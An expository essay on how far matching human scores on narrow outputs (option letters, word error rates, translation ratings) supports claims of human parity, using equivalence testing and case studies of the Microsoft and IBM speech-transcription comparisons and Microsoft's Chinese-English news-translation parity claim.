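# What matching human output on a narrow channel shows about an AI model

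## What a narrow output channel is and what failing to tell two systems apart shows

Researchers and companies often judge an AI model by giving it the same test as people, recording the answers and comparing the scores. When the model reaches the human score, they may call it "human-level" at, for example, reading images or medicine. The credibility of that label depends partly on how much of the model's and the people's behaviour they recorded.

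In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) divided 960 questions about pictures among 153 people and gave the whole set to 20 vision-language models, which accept images as well as text. Most trials offered two options, and the accuracy comparison uses only the option each person or model chose. It therefore treats a correct answer the same way whether a person found a small sign at the edge of the photograph or guessed, and whether a model read the sign or picked the likelier-sounding option without using the picture.

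A system's *output channel* is the form in which its behaviour reaches the evaluator, such as an option letter, a transcript, a number or a typed chat. A *narrow channel* records little of what the system could show. A *wider test* of the same ability records more because it is longer, interactive, open-ended or physical. Narrow channels are common because an option letter takes almost no effort to mark and two markers will hardly ever disagree about it. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks (standard tests) for large language models (LLMs), which learn from text to predict and produce language and now often handle images, audio and actions too. Of these benchmarks, 81.3% scored at least some answers by exact matching against a key, and 40.7% used no other scoring method.

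An evaluator usually wants to know about the *construct*, the ability or trait the test is meant to measure, such as reasoning or clinical skill. *Construct validity* is the degree to which a test score is evidence about the construct, though psychologists have long argued over what else the term should cover. It is lowered by *shortcuts*, which are ways of getting the right answer without the ability the question's author had in mind.

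Human performance needs to be measured as carefully as the model's. A *human baseline* is the measured performance of people on the test, along with who they were and how they worked. Kang and colleagues varied only the viewing conditions. People who saw each image for 80 milliseconds and then read the question got 66.9% right, while people who read the question first and looked for as long as they liked got 81.0%. Of the same 20 models, 13 beat the first group and only six beat the second. Of the 101 benchmark reports that Kang and colleagues audited, 52 gave no human baseline and just one stated a time limit for its human participants. Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that existing baselines are too loosely designed and documented to support claims of "super-human" performance. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations,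 developers should state how many people took the test, their qualifications, how they were recruited and what resources they could use.

### Three kinds of match

*Parity* means that a system's average score on a stated test equals that of a stated group of people. It is the easiest match to report and the least informative, because an average does not show which questions each side got wrong. If a model and a person each answer 90 of 100 questions correctly, they may have missed the same ten questions or ten entirely different ones.

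Geirhos and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed a measure called *error consistency* to separate these cases. It starts from the share of questions on which both sides are right or both are wrong, and corrects for the agreement that two unrelated systems with the same scores would reach by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

In the example, chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If the two sides miss the same ten questions, observed agreement and κ are both 1. If they share no mistakes, observed agreement is 0.80 and κ is about −0.11, slightly worse than chance. Each side's accuracy is 0.9 in both cases. *LAION-C* (2025) reports κ values of only 0.15 to 0.45 between humans and models on an image-recognition benchmark. Even a high κ would not prove that two systems use the same strategy. Geirhos and colleagues point out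 that systems with the same strategy must make similar errors, but that different strategies can also produce similar errors.

Individual errors can also show what is wrong with a baseline. Each model in the *HumanVQA* study correctly answered between 32 and 71 items that most unhurried viewers missed. For the eleven strongest models that process image and question together, 76% of these items came from three benchmarks that supply only 30% of the test. Small targets in large images may have been too small to make out on the participants' screens, in which case the "human errors" were due more to the display than to human vision.

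Another kind of match concerns who produced the output. Two sources are *indistinguishable* when a stated judge or statistical test cannot identify the source of the recorded outputs better than chance, so a claim that they are indistinguishable must name the judge or test. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, asked people to sort magazine and newspaper articles from imitations by the LLMs of the time. Four readers who seldom or never used LLMs for writing flagged 57% of the AI articles as AI-generated, but also about 52% of the human ones, which is close to chance, though they rated their confidence at 4 out of 5. Five readers who used LLMs for writing daily or almost daily caught 93% of the AI articles in the same batch, and their majority vote misclassified only one of 300 articles.

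The judge can also be a program. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) uses a statistical test of whether prompts and answers drawn from two sources could have come from a single distribution. In *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026), a simple classifier that used only stylistic features separated human from AI text with over 90% accuracy in most conditions, but with only 79% for one model's writing. Failing such a test need not count against a model's ability, because an essay can be as good as any person's and still be identifiable as AI-written by its punctuation.

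### What the record leaves out

A result from probability theory, the *data processing inequality*, makes precise what a match or a mismatch on a narrow channel can support. Let P be the distribution of everything a model might do on a task drawn at random, including its answer, its reasons and its hesitations. Let Q be the same for the people, or for a second model. The distance between them is the largest gap between the probabilities that P and Q give to any one event E:

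D(P, Q) = max over E of |P(E) − Q(E)|

When the distance D is 0, the two sources behave identically, and when it is 1, a single observation can identify the source. *The matrix-vector complexity of Ax=b* (2026), a numerical analysis paper, reviews these standard results, including the fact that a judge guessing the source of one sample, when both sources are equally likely, is right at most ½(1 + D) of the time.

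Now let f be a recording rule, for instance "keep the option letter and drop the rest". For every such rule,

D(f(P), f(Q)) ≤ D(P, Q)

Recording can shrink the distance but never increase it. *Adversarial Correctness and Privacy for Probabilistic Data Structures* (2022) proves this in a few lines. With finitely many possible outcomes, the distance is half the sum of the gaps |P − Q| over all of them. A recording rule groups some outcomes together. Within a group, an outcome that is more common under P can offset one that is more common under Q, so the new sum cannot exceed the old one.

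Imagine two systems that both choose the right letter 90% of the time. System A gives sound reasons in 90% of cases and System B in only 45%:

| What happens on a random question | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Right letter, sound reasons | 90% | 45% |
| Right letter, unsound reasons | 0% | 45% |
| Wrong letter | 10% | 10% |

When the evaluator records the reasons, the distance is ½(0.45 + 0.45 + 0) = 0.45, and the best judge names the source correctly 72.5% of the time from one answer. With ten answers the judge is nearly certain to be right, because System B answers ten questions with no case from the middle row only about once in 400 tries. If the evaluator records only whether each answer is right or wrong, the top two rows merge and the distance falls to zero. The judge can then do no better than chance, even with ten million marks on random questions.

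A match on a narrow channel therefore leaves open any difference that the record drops. A difference that appears there is real, provided that the gap is larger than sampling error and the evaluator treated both sides alike. A model that beats people who had 80 milliseconds to look does differ from them on the record, but part of the gap comes from the time limit. The inequality also doesn't establish whether a difference matters to the construct, as the punctuation example shows.

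A human judge is also a recording rule, and a severe one, because the judge reduces a whole article to the verdict "human" or "AI". The inexperienced readers' failure to tell the articles apart therefore set no limit on how different the two kinds were. Experienced readers found a large difference between them in the same texts.

Real cases resemble Systems A and B, though less neatly. *Hidden flaws behind expert-level accuracy of multimodal GPT-4 vision in medicine* reports that GPT-4V, an early image-reading model from OpenAI, matched or beat physicians at choosing answers in eight of nine specialties, but eight of the nine physicians found flaws in the reasons it gave. *Reasoning Jury* (2026) describes a panel of models that searched another model's solutions to a mathematics competition for faulty steps. Solutions with the right final number contained an average of 0.17 fatal defects,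 compared with 2.31 for those with a wrong one. In this case, the final answer was good but incomplete evidence about the reasoning.

### When the difference is not significant

Systems A and B had exactly equal scores. Real scores seldom agree so exactly, and evaluators then fall back on a significance test. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 questions right and people get 88 of 100. The 95% interval for the gap, in percentage points, is

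2 ± 1.96 × 100 × √(0.90 × 0.10/100 + 0.88 × 0.12/100) = 2 ± 8.7

or roughly −7 to +11. Zero lies inside, so the evaluator reports "no significant difference" and many readers take that as parity. But the data fit a model that is ten points better than people about as well as they fit one that is six points worse.

Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, explains that a non-significant result may just mean that the study was too small to detect the effect. He found 108 articles in one psychology journal that used the words "no effect", and nearly all of them based that conclusion on a non-significant result. Comparisons of people and AI sometimes make the same inference. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a systematic review, lists a study in which 45 licensed clinicians "could not distinguish" an AI's psychological advice from an expert's, based on p = .27, and another that relied on eight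 reviewers.

No procedure can show that a gap is exactly zero, short of testing everyone on everything. An evaluator can show that it is too small to care about, and for that needs an *equivalence margin*, the largest difference that he or she decides in advance to treat as no difference. The usual procedure runs two one-sided tests. One tries to reject the hypothesis that the model trails people by the margin or more, the other that it leads by the margin or more. If both succeed at the 5% level, the evaluator may call the two sides equivalent. This comes to the same thing as checking that the 90% interval lies wholly inside the margin (90% because each test leaves out 5% at its own end). With a margin of 5 points and the same scores of 90% and 88%, the verdict depends on how many questions each side answered:

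| Questions per side | 95% interval for the gap | 90% interval for the gap | Verdict with a margin of ±5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −6.7 to +10.7 | −5.3 to +9.3 | Undecided |
| 1,000 | −0.7 to +4.7 | −0.3 to +4.3 | Equivalent, no significant difference |
| 10,000 | +1.1 to +2.9 | +1.3 to +2.7 | Equivalent, and significantly different |

The last row describes a gap that is real but smaller than the evaluator cares about. *NOLLI* (2026), a puzzle benchmark in Korean and English, reports such a case, which it calls "statistically distinguishable, practically equivalent". With a margin of 10 points, 12 models performed equivalently in the two languages, although a significance test could detect gaps of up to 4.8 points in four of them.

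These intervals are calculated as if the two sets of answers were independent. If both sides answer the same questions, comparing the answers question by question usually gives a narrower interval. The interval should be wider if only a handful of people supplied the human answers.

Evaluators have to set the margin before seeing the data. Otherwise, an evaluator who saw the first row could choose ±10 and announce equivalence from 100 questions. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends tying the margin to something outside the study, such as a service agreement or a known level of noise. In medicine, for example, *Making 'null effects' informative* cites a margin of 9 millimetres on a 100-millimetre pain scale, because that is the change at which patients with back pain say they feel "slightly better". *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) instead reports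 the smallest margin at which the data would support equivalence. For scores of 90 and 88 out of 100, that margin is 9.3 points, and readers can decide whether a gap of that size is negligible.

Even a proper equivalence test shows a match only on the quantity tested. *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared eight LLMs playing survey respondents with 843 Americans. When a proposed affordable-housing development moved from two miles away to an eighth of a mile, homeowners' support fell by 0.285 points more than renters' on a four-point scale. Only Qwen 2.5 14B, at 0.242, passed the equivalence test, which used a margin of 0.20 fixed beforehand. That margin is generous, at 70% of the human effect. Even so, the model's answers typically varied only about a tenth as much as people's within the same group, and changing the order of the questions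 shifted its result by 0.367, more than the human effect itself.

### Narrow outputs and narrow inputs

So far, what the evaluator records has been narrow. The range of questions can also be narrow, which has different consequences.

An answer to a four-option question carries at most two bits of information, so 100 such answers carry at most 200 bits, or 25 bytes. If the answer key leaks into a model's training data, storing it takes very little space, and a perfect score then shows only that the model has the key. The weakness comes from the fixed list of questions, since a model could also store the larger key that longer answers would require.

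Even one-bit answers can be strong evidence if the system cannot foresee the questions. *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (Shieber, 2007), an essay on whether conversation can reveal intelligence, borrows an example from computer science. Peter says he can tell that two enormous networks of points and links differ in structure. Victoria cannot check this herself, so she secretly picks one of the networks, shuffles the labels on its points, and asks Peter which one it was. If the networks differ and Peter can see how, he answers correctly every time. If they have the same structure, the shuffled copy contains no clue and he can only guess. A guesser has less than a one-in-a-million chance of being right 20 times in a row, and those 20 answers give Victoria just 20 bits.

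The same reasoning extends to abilities in general. If an evaluator draws questions at random from a large space and a system gets at least 75% of them right, Shieber shows that the chance of its being able to answer fewer than half of *all* the questions in that space is below e^(−k/16), where k is the number asked. For 100 questions that is about 1 in 500, and for 1,000 about 1 in 10²⁷. (For yes-or-no questions the bar would have to sit above half, since a coin reaches half unaided.)

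A system cannot get around this by memorising answers. The storage needed for a fixed list of questions grows in proportion to the list, but the storage needed for every possible question grows exponentially with the length of the questions. English carries roughly one bit per character, so there are about 2²⁰⁰, or 10⁶⁰, different passages of 200 characters. No computer could store yes-or-no answers to more than a tiny fraction of them. The method shows that the system can answer the kind of questions the evaluator sampled. As with System B, it does not show whether the system could also explain its answers.

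All of this holds only if the evaluator chooses the questions freely and keeps them secret. Shieber describes the "cooked demo", in which the questioner stays on topics that the system's builders have prepared. The transcript can look convincing to an outsider, who cannot tell that the questions were not a fair sample. Someone who reads a model's score on a published exam is in much the same position, unless the evaluator has checked that the questions were new to the model.

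## Transcribing telephone calls

A transcript of a telephone call keeps the words and drops almost everything else, including tone, timing and whether the listener understood what the speaker meant. In 2016 Microsoft researchers reported that their speech-to-text program had matched professional transcribers on this narrow channel. The following year IBM measured human transcribers again on the same recordings and found them considerably more accurate than Microsoft had.

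Both companies used the *word error rate*, the standard score in the field. A program aligns the transcript with a reference transcript and counts the substitutions (S), deletions (D) and insertions (I) that separate the two. It then divides the total by N, the number of words in the reference:

word error rate = (S + D + I) / N

*A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors* (Harrington, Wormald and Buckley, 2026) gives the example of a speaker who says "I was at home". The transcript "He was at home" contains one substitution, "I was home" one deletion and "I was not at home" one insertion. All three have a word error rate of 1/4, or 25%, although dropping "at" doesn't change the meaning and adding "not" reverses it. The rate can exceed 100% if there are enough insertions.

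### The human score in 2016 and 2017

Xiong, Droppo and colleagues (2016), in *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*, compared machine and human transcriptions of telephone calls that the US standards agency NIST had used for an evaluation in 2000. In the Switchboard part, strangers discuss an assigned topic, and in the CallHome part, friends and family talk about whatever they like. The machine's error rate was 5.8% on Switchboard, against 5.9% for people, and 11.0% on CallHome, against 11.3%. Each part has a little over 21,000 words, so the machine made about 20 fewer word errors than people on Switchboard and 65 fewer on CallHome.

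Until then, most researchers had put the human error rate at 4%, a figure that Xiong and colleagues traced to a "personal communication" with no data behind it. To get a better figure, they used a commercial vendor that already transcribed speech for Microsoft every week, and one week added the test recordings to its work-list without comment. One person transcribed each recording from scratch, and a second listened again and corrected the text. Both heard the same short, single-speaker clips as the machine, so they heard each voice separately but couldn't hear the other half of the conversation.

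The human transcripts were therefore ordinary commercial work. The machine transcripts came from a more elaborate system that combined the output of several neural networks. The best single network had an error rate of 6.4% on Switchboard and 12.2% on CallHome, so none of them would have reached parity alone.

Saon, Kurata and colleagues (2017), in *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines*, thought 5.9% looked high and commissioned their own transcripts for IBM. Stolcke and Droppo (2017), in *Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription*, later set out how the two procedures differed:

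| | Microsoft, 2016 | IBM, 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Transcribers | The vendor's usual staff | Three people with good records on earlier projects, and a senior checker |
| Vendor's knowledge of the study | None | Full, with active involvement |
| Preparation | No special instructions | Practice in the conventions behind the reference transcripts |
| Time per hour of audio | Normal production pace | 12 to 14 hours, plus about 2 for checking |
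| Audio | Isolated clips of one speaker | The entire conversation |
| Score reported | The vendor's finished transcript | The best of the three transcribers, after checking |
| Switchboard error rate | 5.9% | 5.1% |
| CallHome error rate | 11.3% | 6.8% |

Saon and colleagues published all three transcribers' scores before and after checking, so we can separate some of these changes. On CallHome, the three averaged 7.9% in their first drafts and 7.4% after the senior colleague's corrections, and the best of them had 6.8%. Checking and picking the best transcriber therefore explain only 1.1 of the 4.5 points between the two companies' figures. The other 3.4 points were already in the first drafts, so they must come from the choice of people, their preparation, the extra listening or the fuller audio, but nobody varied these one at a time. Stolcke and Droppo suspect the audio, because a listener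 who has the whole call can get used to a speaker's style and work out unfamiliar words.

The extra time probably helped too. On CallHome, Microsoft's transcribers left out "I" 73 times and "and" 59 times, while IBM's best transcriber left out "I" 20 times and "and" 18 times. Xiong and colleagues at Microsoft had suggested that people skip words when they must work fast or don't like to write down a guess.

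Against IBM's figures for human transcribers, Microsoft's machine was 0.7 points worse than people on Switchboard and 4.2 points worse on CallHome. IBM's own newer machine, with error rates of 5.5% and 10.3%, also did worse than people, and Saon and colleagues called parity on CallHome "a distant dream". The human figures come from only three transcribers. If these three are typical of careful professionals, the 95% interval for the average careful professional's error rate is about 4.6% to 6.0% on Switchboard and 6.1% to 8.7% on CallHome. Both machines are within the Switchboard interval but well outside the CallHome one. People were therefore clearly better on CallHome's calls between friends and family, but the results don't settle whether they were better on Switchboard's calls between strangers.

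The 2016 claim is true only in a narrower form. Microsoft's machine matched the transcripts that a large company was buying at the time, but not the transcripts people can produce when they are careful. The result is useful for choosing between the machine and the company's vendor.

Saon and colleagues' second objection was that 36 of the 40 Switchboard test speakers also appear in the standard training recordings, so a machine could have learned their voices. Stolcke and Droppo checked this by comparing error rates for the other four speakers with those for the 36. The machine's error rate was 7.5% for the four and 5.9% for the rest. Human transcribers, who had no such training, showed a similar gap, with 7.7% against 6.0%. The four speakers were apparently harder to transcribe, although a comparison with so few speakers could easily miss a small benefit from familiar voices.

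### Comparing the mistakes

Stolcke and Droppo, who had both worked on the Microsoft system, also compared its errors with those of the vendor's transcribers. The system and the transcribers tended to have higher error rates on the same speakers. The correlation between the two rates was 0.65 across Switchboard speakers and 0.73 across CallHome speakers, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship. Two CallHome speakers were outliers, with machine error rates of 37.5% and 64.7%. Both had spoken only a little on a line used mostly by someone else, and the system treated each line as having one speaker. Without these two, the CallHome correlation rises to 0.80.

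Something about the speech, perhaps a bad line or mumbling, therefore made transcription hard for both. This comparison is coarser than the question-by-question error consistency of Geirhos and colleagues, since two transcribers can both struggle with a caller but get different words wrong.

The machine and the human transcribers also made very similar kinds of error. Both mostly confused or dropped short words, writing "is" for "was" or leaving out "I", "it" and "and". The one exception was that the machine often wrote an acknowledgement ("uh-huh") where a speaker hesitated ("uh"). It did so 45 times on CallHome, compared with five for people, and 29 times on Switchboard, compared with four. This adds only about 0.2 points to the error rate, but it reverses the speaker's meaning, because people say "uh" to ask the other person to wait and "uh-huh" to tell them to go on.

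Stolcke and Droppo suggest that people keep track of whose turn it is to speak, which the machine had no means of doing. Xiong and colleagues offer another explanation, that the hurried transcripts in the training data label these sounds inconsistently. IBM's error lists make it doubtful that either explanation is complete. IBM's machine learned from much the same recordings and made this mistake only four times on Switchboard, while IBM's best human transcriber made it 11 times on CallHome. The exception seems to have been specific to one system.

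Stolcke and Droppo then ran a more direct test on the exhibition floor of a speech-processing conference. Visitors saw one utterance at a time on a screen, with the reference, human and machine transcripts side by side and the differences highlighted. They had to say which transcript was the human one. They were right in 188 of 353 trials (53.3%), which is not significantly better than chance (p ≈ 0.12).

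The 95% interval around that result runs from 48.1% to 58.5%, so judges may have been guessing or may have had a modest ability to tell the two apart. An equivalence test would pass only with a margin of nearly 8 points around 50%. The interval is probably too narrow, because it treats the trials as independent even though visitors could play as often as they liked. A small advantage would also add up over a long transcript. If judges really are right 53.3% of the time, a majority vote over 1,001 independent utterances would identify the human transcriber about 98% of the time.

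The conference visitors who acted as judges had no audio either, because technical problems kept the software from playing the recordings. They could see that a transcript had a word wrong, but could not hear whether a person might have made the same mistake. A machine error that no listener would make may look like an ordinary one in the transcript.

The scoring software had also normalised the text, removing differences of convention between transcripts. That is reasonable for testing whether the *errors* look human, but the result then doesn't show whether the transcripts a customer would receive look human. Some clues remained, such as human misspellings.

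The test was demanding in other respects. It showed only utterances on which the two transcripts differed and at least one was wrong, so identical pairs did not dilute the score. Most visitors knew something about speech processing, and Stolcke and Droppo had told them about the "uh" and "uh-huh" confusion, though knowing the field doesn't give someone practice at spotting machine transcripts. The result is decent evidence that it was hard to tell whether a person or a machine had made a single error in cleaned-up text, though Stolcke and Droppo call it preliminary.

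### Where machines lead and where they trail

Machines have since overtaken paid human services on Switchboard. Faria, Janin and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Zero Oracle Word Error Rate on the Switchboard Benchmark*, hired a linguist to correct the reference transcripts and rescored the machines and human services. A research system from IBM had an error rate of 2.3%, while the two best human services had 4.3% and 4.8%. The comparison slightly favours the IBM system, because most of the test speakers were in its training data and IBM's researchers acknowledged tuning its settings on the test itself. But some commercial recognisers came close to the human services, with error rates of 4.5% and 5.0% on unsegmented recordings.

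The corrections lowered the error rates of six recognisers by between 1.7 and 2.4 points, mostly by undoing a script that had expanded every contraction in the reference, so that "I'm" became "I am". By comparison, Microsoft's 2016 parity claim on Switchboard rested on a gap of 0.1 points. McGuire (2025) notes in *Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English* that the reference for spontaneous conversation is also produced by human transcribers, so scoring other people against it is somewhat circular.

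Live transcription is harder. Chattopadhyay, Erdmann and Ostendorf (2026), in *Beyond Fresh Starts*, tested two models meant for voice assistants, which can use only 0.16 seconds of later audio when choosing a word. The lowest error rates were 10.2% on Switchboard and 13.5% on CallHome. These are higher than Microsoft's from 2016, but the test recordings and scoring were different, and the older system did not have to work in real time. The models did worst at the start of a turn, where the error rate on the first word was between 28% and 35% even with the best method.

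Current recognisers transcribe noisy recordings of read sentences better than ordinary listeners do. In *Too Good to Be True*, de Oliveira, Peer and Gerkmann (2026) played such recordings to 20 people, who could pause and replay them, and gave the same audio to several recognisers. The noise ranged from slightly louder than the voice to much quieter. People got 14.4% of the words wrong, while the two best recognisers got 5.0% and 5.9% wrong. Older designs got 30% and 42% wrong, so the advantage is recent. The listeners came from varied backgrounds, and IBM's experience suggests that selected professionals with more time would have narrowed the gap. *Mapping ASR systems onto the human auditory spectrum* cites an experiment in which OpenAI's Whisper-large-v3 beat native listeners in most kinds of noise but only equalled them in the noise of a real pub.

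People can still transcribe speech more accurately than a machine when they know the speaker. *Personalized Automatic Speech Recognition for a Dysarthric and Tracheostomic Speaker* (2026) describes a recogniser for one Czech speaker whose speech is badly impaired. It uses the character error rate, which is like the word error rate but counts letters. Eight strangers averaged 118%, so they understood practically nothing. Four of the speaker's assistants averaged 71%, and the best of them, at 42%, was significantly more accurate than the machine. That assistant already knew a good deal about what the speaker was likely to say, which is an unfair advantage in a test of hearing but normal in conversation.

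Several other weaknesses of machines are well documented, but the studies that document them had no human listeners, so they show where machines fail and not that people would do better:

- **Rare words.** Borodin, Kudryavtsev and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Verifier's Floor*, ran three recognisers on recordings of people reading aloud. Each missed between 30% and 33% of very rare words, those that occur less than about once in three million. One of them missed only 1.5% of common words. Very rare words made up under 4% of the text, so they add little more than a point to the average, but many of them are names. Some of the misses are just spelling variants.
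- **Regional accents.** The best average error rate on a public leaderboard was about 4.4% in November 2026, according to Harrington and colleagues. When they gave a popular open recogniser five minutes of clear speech from each of 13 young British men with regional accents, about 10% of the transcript was wrong. Of the substitutions, 88.5% changed the meaning, as when "I did look at that" became "I didn't look at that". The recogniser also supplied words for 57 of the 69 stretches that three linguists had given up on as unintelligible.
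- **Overlapping voices.** He, Zi and colleagues (2026), in *MS-Bench*, tested seven systems on meetings, dinner parties and other group conversations. When other voices covered at least half of an utterance, word errors rose by 27 to 39 percentage points compared with utterances that had no overlap. The best system's overall error rate was 22.5%. *Building a Production Greek-English Speech Recognizer* (2026) reports that when two people talked at once in English meetings, its recogniser caught only about 18% of the second voice's words, although such moments made up just 3.2% of the audio.

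The telephone tests could hardly have revealed the last problem, because the two ends of each call were recorded separately. *Moravec's Paradox* (Noever and McKee, 2025) did compare people with machines on overlapping and distorted speech, and reports 52% correct for people against 6.9% for the best model. But the human figure comes from nine volunteers, and the paper elsewhere describes human performance as "near-perfect". The models tested are also old by now. A large human advantage in crowded rooms is plausible, but this experiment is weak evidence for it.

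None of these studies compares a current recogniser with careful transcribers on CallHome, where people led by four points in 2017, so they do not show whether machines have caught up on those calls.

Two machines can also perform alike in one recording condition and differently in another. Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Word Error Rate*, dictated messages to eleven systems. In a quiet room, Zoom's recogniser had an error rate of 7.4% and OpenAI's GPT-Live-Transcribe had one of 7.3%. When the speaker whispered, Zoom's rate rose to 34.7%, mainly because it left out 28% of the words, while OpenAI's rose to 8.8%. This part of the study had only one speaker and 16 whispered messages. On a separate collection of 107 speakers, however, Zoom's system was again among the four that left out many whispered words, while six others left out under 2%.

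### Building a human baseline

In *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022) observed that machine learning had no agreed way of measuring people for such comparisons, and proposed one. An agreed method would have to settle differences like the one between Microsoft and IBM, which both made an honest effort but measured human error rates of 11.3% and 6.8% on the same calls. Image tests have the same problem. The published human accuracy on one benchmark was 99%, but people in a study by Kang and colleagues reached only 61%, even with unlimited viewing time. That study used a sample of the questions and a different answer format.

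An evaluator first has to decide which people the claim is about. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) recommends a large, demographically representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. That sample suits a claim about people in general, but it would be a poor test of whether a machine can replace a court transcriber. The evaluator also has to decide how much effort the human transcription should involve. As Stolcke and Droppo note, IBM could have hired still more transcribers or let them confer, and the human error rate would presumably have fallen further. Because there is no natural stopping point, the evaluator has to choose a level of effort before seeing the scores and name it in the claim, so that readers can check it, as they can with "matches a two-pass commercial transcript".

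Fair conditions for comparing people with a machine are hard to set. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* calls for giving both the same tasks, instructions, response format and tools. Microsoft followed that principle when it gave people the same isolated clips as the machine. The machine could not have used the rest of the conversation, but people could have, so the identical conditions took away an advantage they would have in the actual job. When identical conditions deprive people of something they normally use, it is best to measure them twice, once with the machine's inputs and once with their normal ones. If only one measurement is practical, the report should list what people had to do without. Kang and colleagues similarly recommend letting people zoom in on images with fine detail, or else labelling the human score as limited by the display.

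The comparison also depends on which human score developers report. *STREAM (ChemBio)* asks them to justify any summary of human performance that is neither the mean nor the measure they used for the model, and to list the differences between the two tests. IBM's headline figures would need such a justification because they are the scores of the transcriber who did best on the test itself. On CallHome, that choice made a difference of 0.6 points. It did little harm because Saon and colleagues also reported the other two transcribers' scores alongside.

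The number of people usually matters more than the number of questions. More than 21,000 words are enough to measure one transcriber quite precisely, but they give little indication of how well another would do. After checking, IBM's three transcribers differed by a full point on CallHome, over three times the gap on which Microsoft had based its claim there. A baseline should therefore include each person's score, or at least the spread, and its uncertainty should be calculated from the differences between people. Of the 101 image benchmarks that Kang and colleagues audited, 28 gave a human score without even the number of people who had produced it.

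Wei and colleagues' complaint about poor documentation applies less to the telephone studies than to most. Because both companies described their procedures, other researchers could work out why the figures disagreed. But neither company checked the answer key, and Faria and colleagues later found that the key introduced more error than the difference in dispute. An independent key is hard to make, even for experts. Harrington and colleagues made theirs by correcting the recogniser's output, and found that trained phoneticians had missed several of its mistakes in the first rounds of review. Any mistakes left in the key would count as correct for the recogniser and as errors for a person who had heard the words properly.

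## Translating news articles

A news article has many good translations, unlike a telephone call, which has more or less one correct transcript. Counting the differences between a translation and a reference is therefore a poor measure of quality, so evaluators often ask bilingual people to rate translations instead. In 2018, Microsoft announced, based on such ratings, that its system had matched professional translators of Chinese news into English.

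In *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (2018), Hassan, Aue and colleagues took their test sentences from a set of 2,001 that WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation, had used the year before. The conference's English version contained errors, so they ordered a new one from a vendor and told its translators to work from scratch. Bilingual crowd workers saw one Chinese sentence with one English translation and rated from 0 to 100 how accurately the English conveyed the meaning. Microsoft's best system averaged 69.0 and the new human translation 68.5, each over at least 1,827 ratings. The conference's version averaged 62.1.

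### When a null result counts as success

Hassan and colleagues define parity in two ways. Under the first definition, a machine has reached parity if a bilingual person judges its translation to be as good as a human one. Under the second, it has reached parity if there is no statistically significant difference between the ratings of its translations and those of human translations on a test set. They chose the second because they wanted a fair and principled procedure, and anyone who has the ratings can check the result. The first definition doesn't specify how many judges must agree or how close two scores must be.

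Under the second definition, however, a developer can get closer to "parity" by collecting fewer ratings or hiring careless raters. Hassan and colleagues collected about as many ratings per system as the conference had, dropped workers who failed to notice deliberately damaged translations, and repeated the test on other sentences, but under their definition, parity would have been easier to claim if they had done less. An equivalence test removes that incentive because sparse data make parity harder to show.

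In repeat tests on three further samples of sentences, the human translation scored above every Microsoft system and led the winner of the main test by 0.7, 2.1 and 1.4 points. None of these leads was statistically significant, so all three samples counted as parity. But with about 600 ratings per system, a lead has to reach roughly 0.11 standard deviations to be significant, and the largest of the three was 0.10. If we pool the three samples, the average lead of 0.07 standard deviations is just significant, but it no longer is if we add the main sample, where the machine did slightly better. These estimates treat the ratings as independent. Hassan and colleagues propose a paired test, which compares the two translations of each sentence, but their software ran an unpaired one, which is usually less sensitive.

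### The source text, the judges and the context

Half of the 2,001 Chinese sentences were originally in English. The conference's translators had put them into Chinese, and Microsoft's system and its vendor then translated them back. Translated text tends to be simpler than original text. In this test set, the original Chinese contained about 13% more distinct words than the same length of translated Chinese.

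Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018), in *Attaining the Unattainable?*, suspected that the simpler half had favoured the machine. They gave five raters 503 sentences from 49 articles, in their original order and with the neighbouring sentences visible. The raters ranked the human translation, Microsoft's and Google Translate's, which produced 6,675 pairwise judgements. They ranked the human translation significantly above Microsoft's for articles originally written in Chinese. For those originally in English, they ranked Microsoft's slightly higher, but the difference was not significant.

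Microsoft's own ratings showed the same pattern. When Toral and colleagues reanalysed them, the human translation led by about 5 points out of 100 on the sentences originally in Chinese, which was significant when they analysed those sentences alone. The lead disappeared on the rest. This is the most damaging of the objections because it requires no new raters or rating method. Simpler Chinese may not be the whole explanation. Toral and colleagues also found grammatical mistakes and mistranslations in the vendor's English for the second half, and suspected that inexperienced translators had produced it or had lightly edited a machine's output.

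They also compared two professional translators with three bilingual researchers in language technology. On a scale derived from the rankings, the professionals put the human translation 1.05 points above Microsoft's. The researchers put it only 0.38 points above, which was not a significant difference. The professionals also agreed with each other more often (κ of 0.25, against 0.13 among the researchers). But all three researchers were native speakers of Chinese, while one of the professionals was a native speaker of English, so the difference may be due as much to familiarity with English as to training. *Audio-Based Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality* (2025) reports that crowd workers tend to mark down human translations that depart from the reference and to favour literal machine ones, which is another reason to distrust untrained judges.

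Microsoft's raters had also judged every sentence in isolation. In a test article about a festival in Hong Kong, the human translator called it the "2016 Ullam Cultural Festival" in both of the first two sentences. Microsoft's system called it the "2016 Ullambana Cultural Festival" in the first and the "2016 Python Cultural Festival" in the second. Someone who reads only the second sentence in English has no particular reason to suspect that the name is mistranslated.

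Pronouns cause similar trouble. Another article is about Zhang Binbin, a woman who competed in shooting at the Olympics. The Chinese sentence has "family" without a possessive, and the system translated it as "his family". Nothing in that sentence shows that "his" is wrong. The system translated each sentence separately, so it lacked the same information as the raters.

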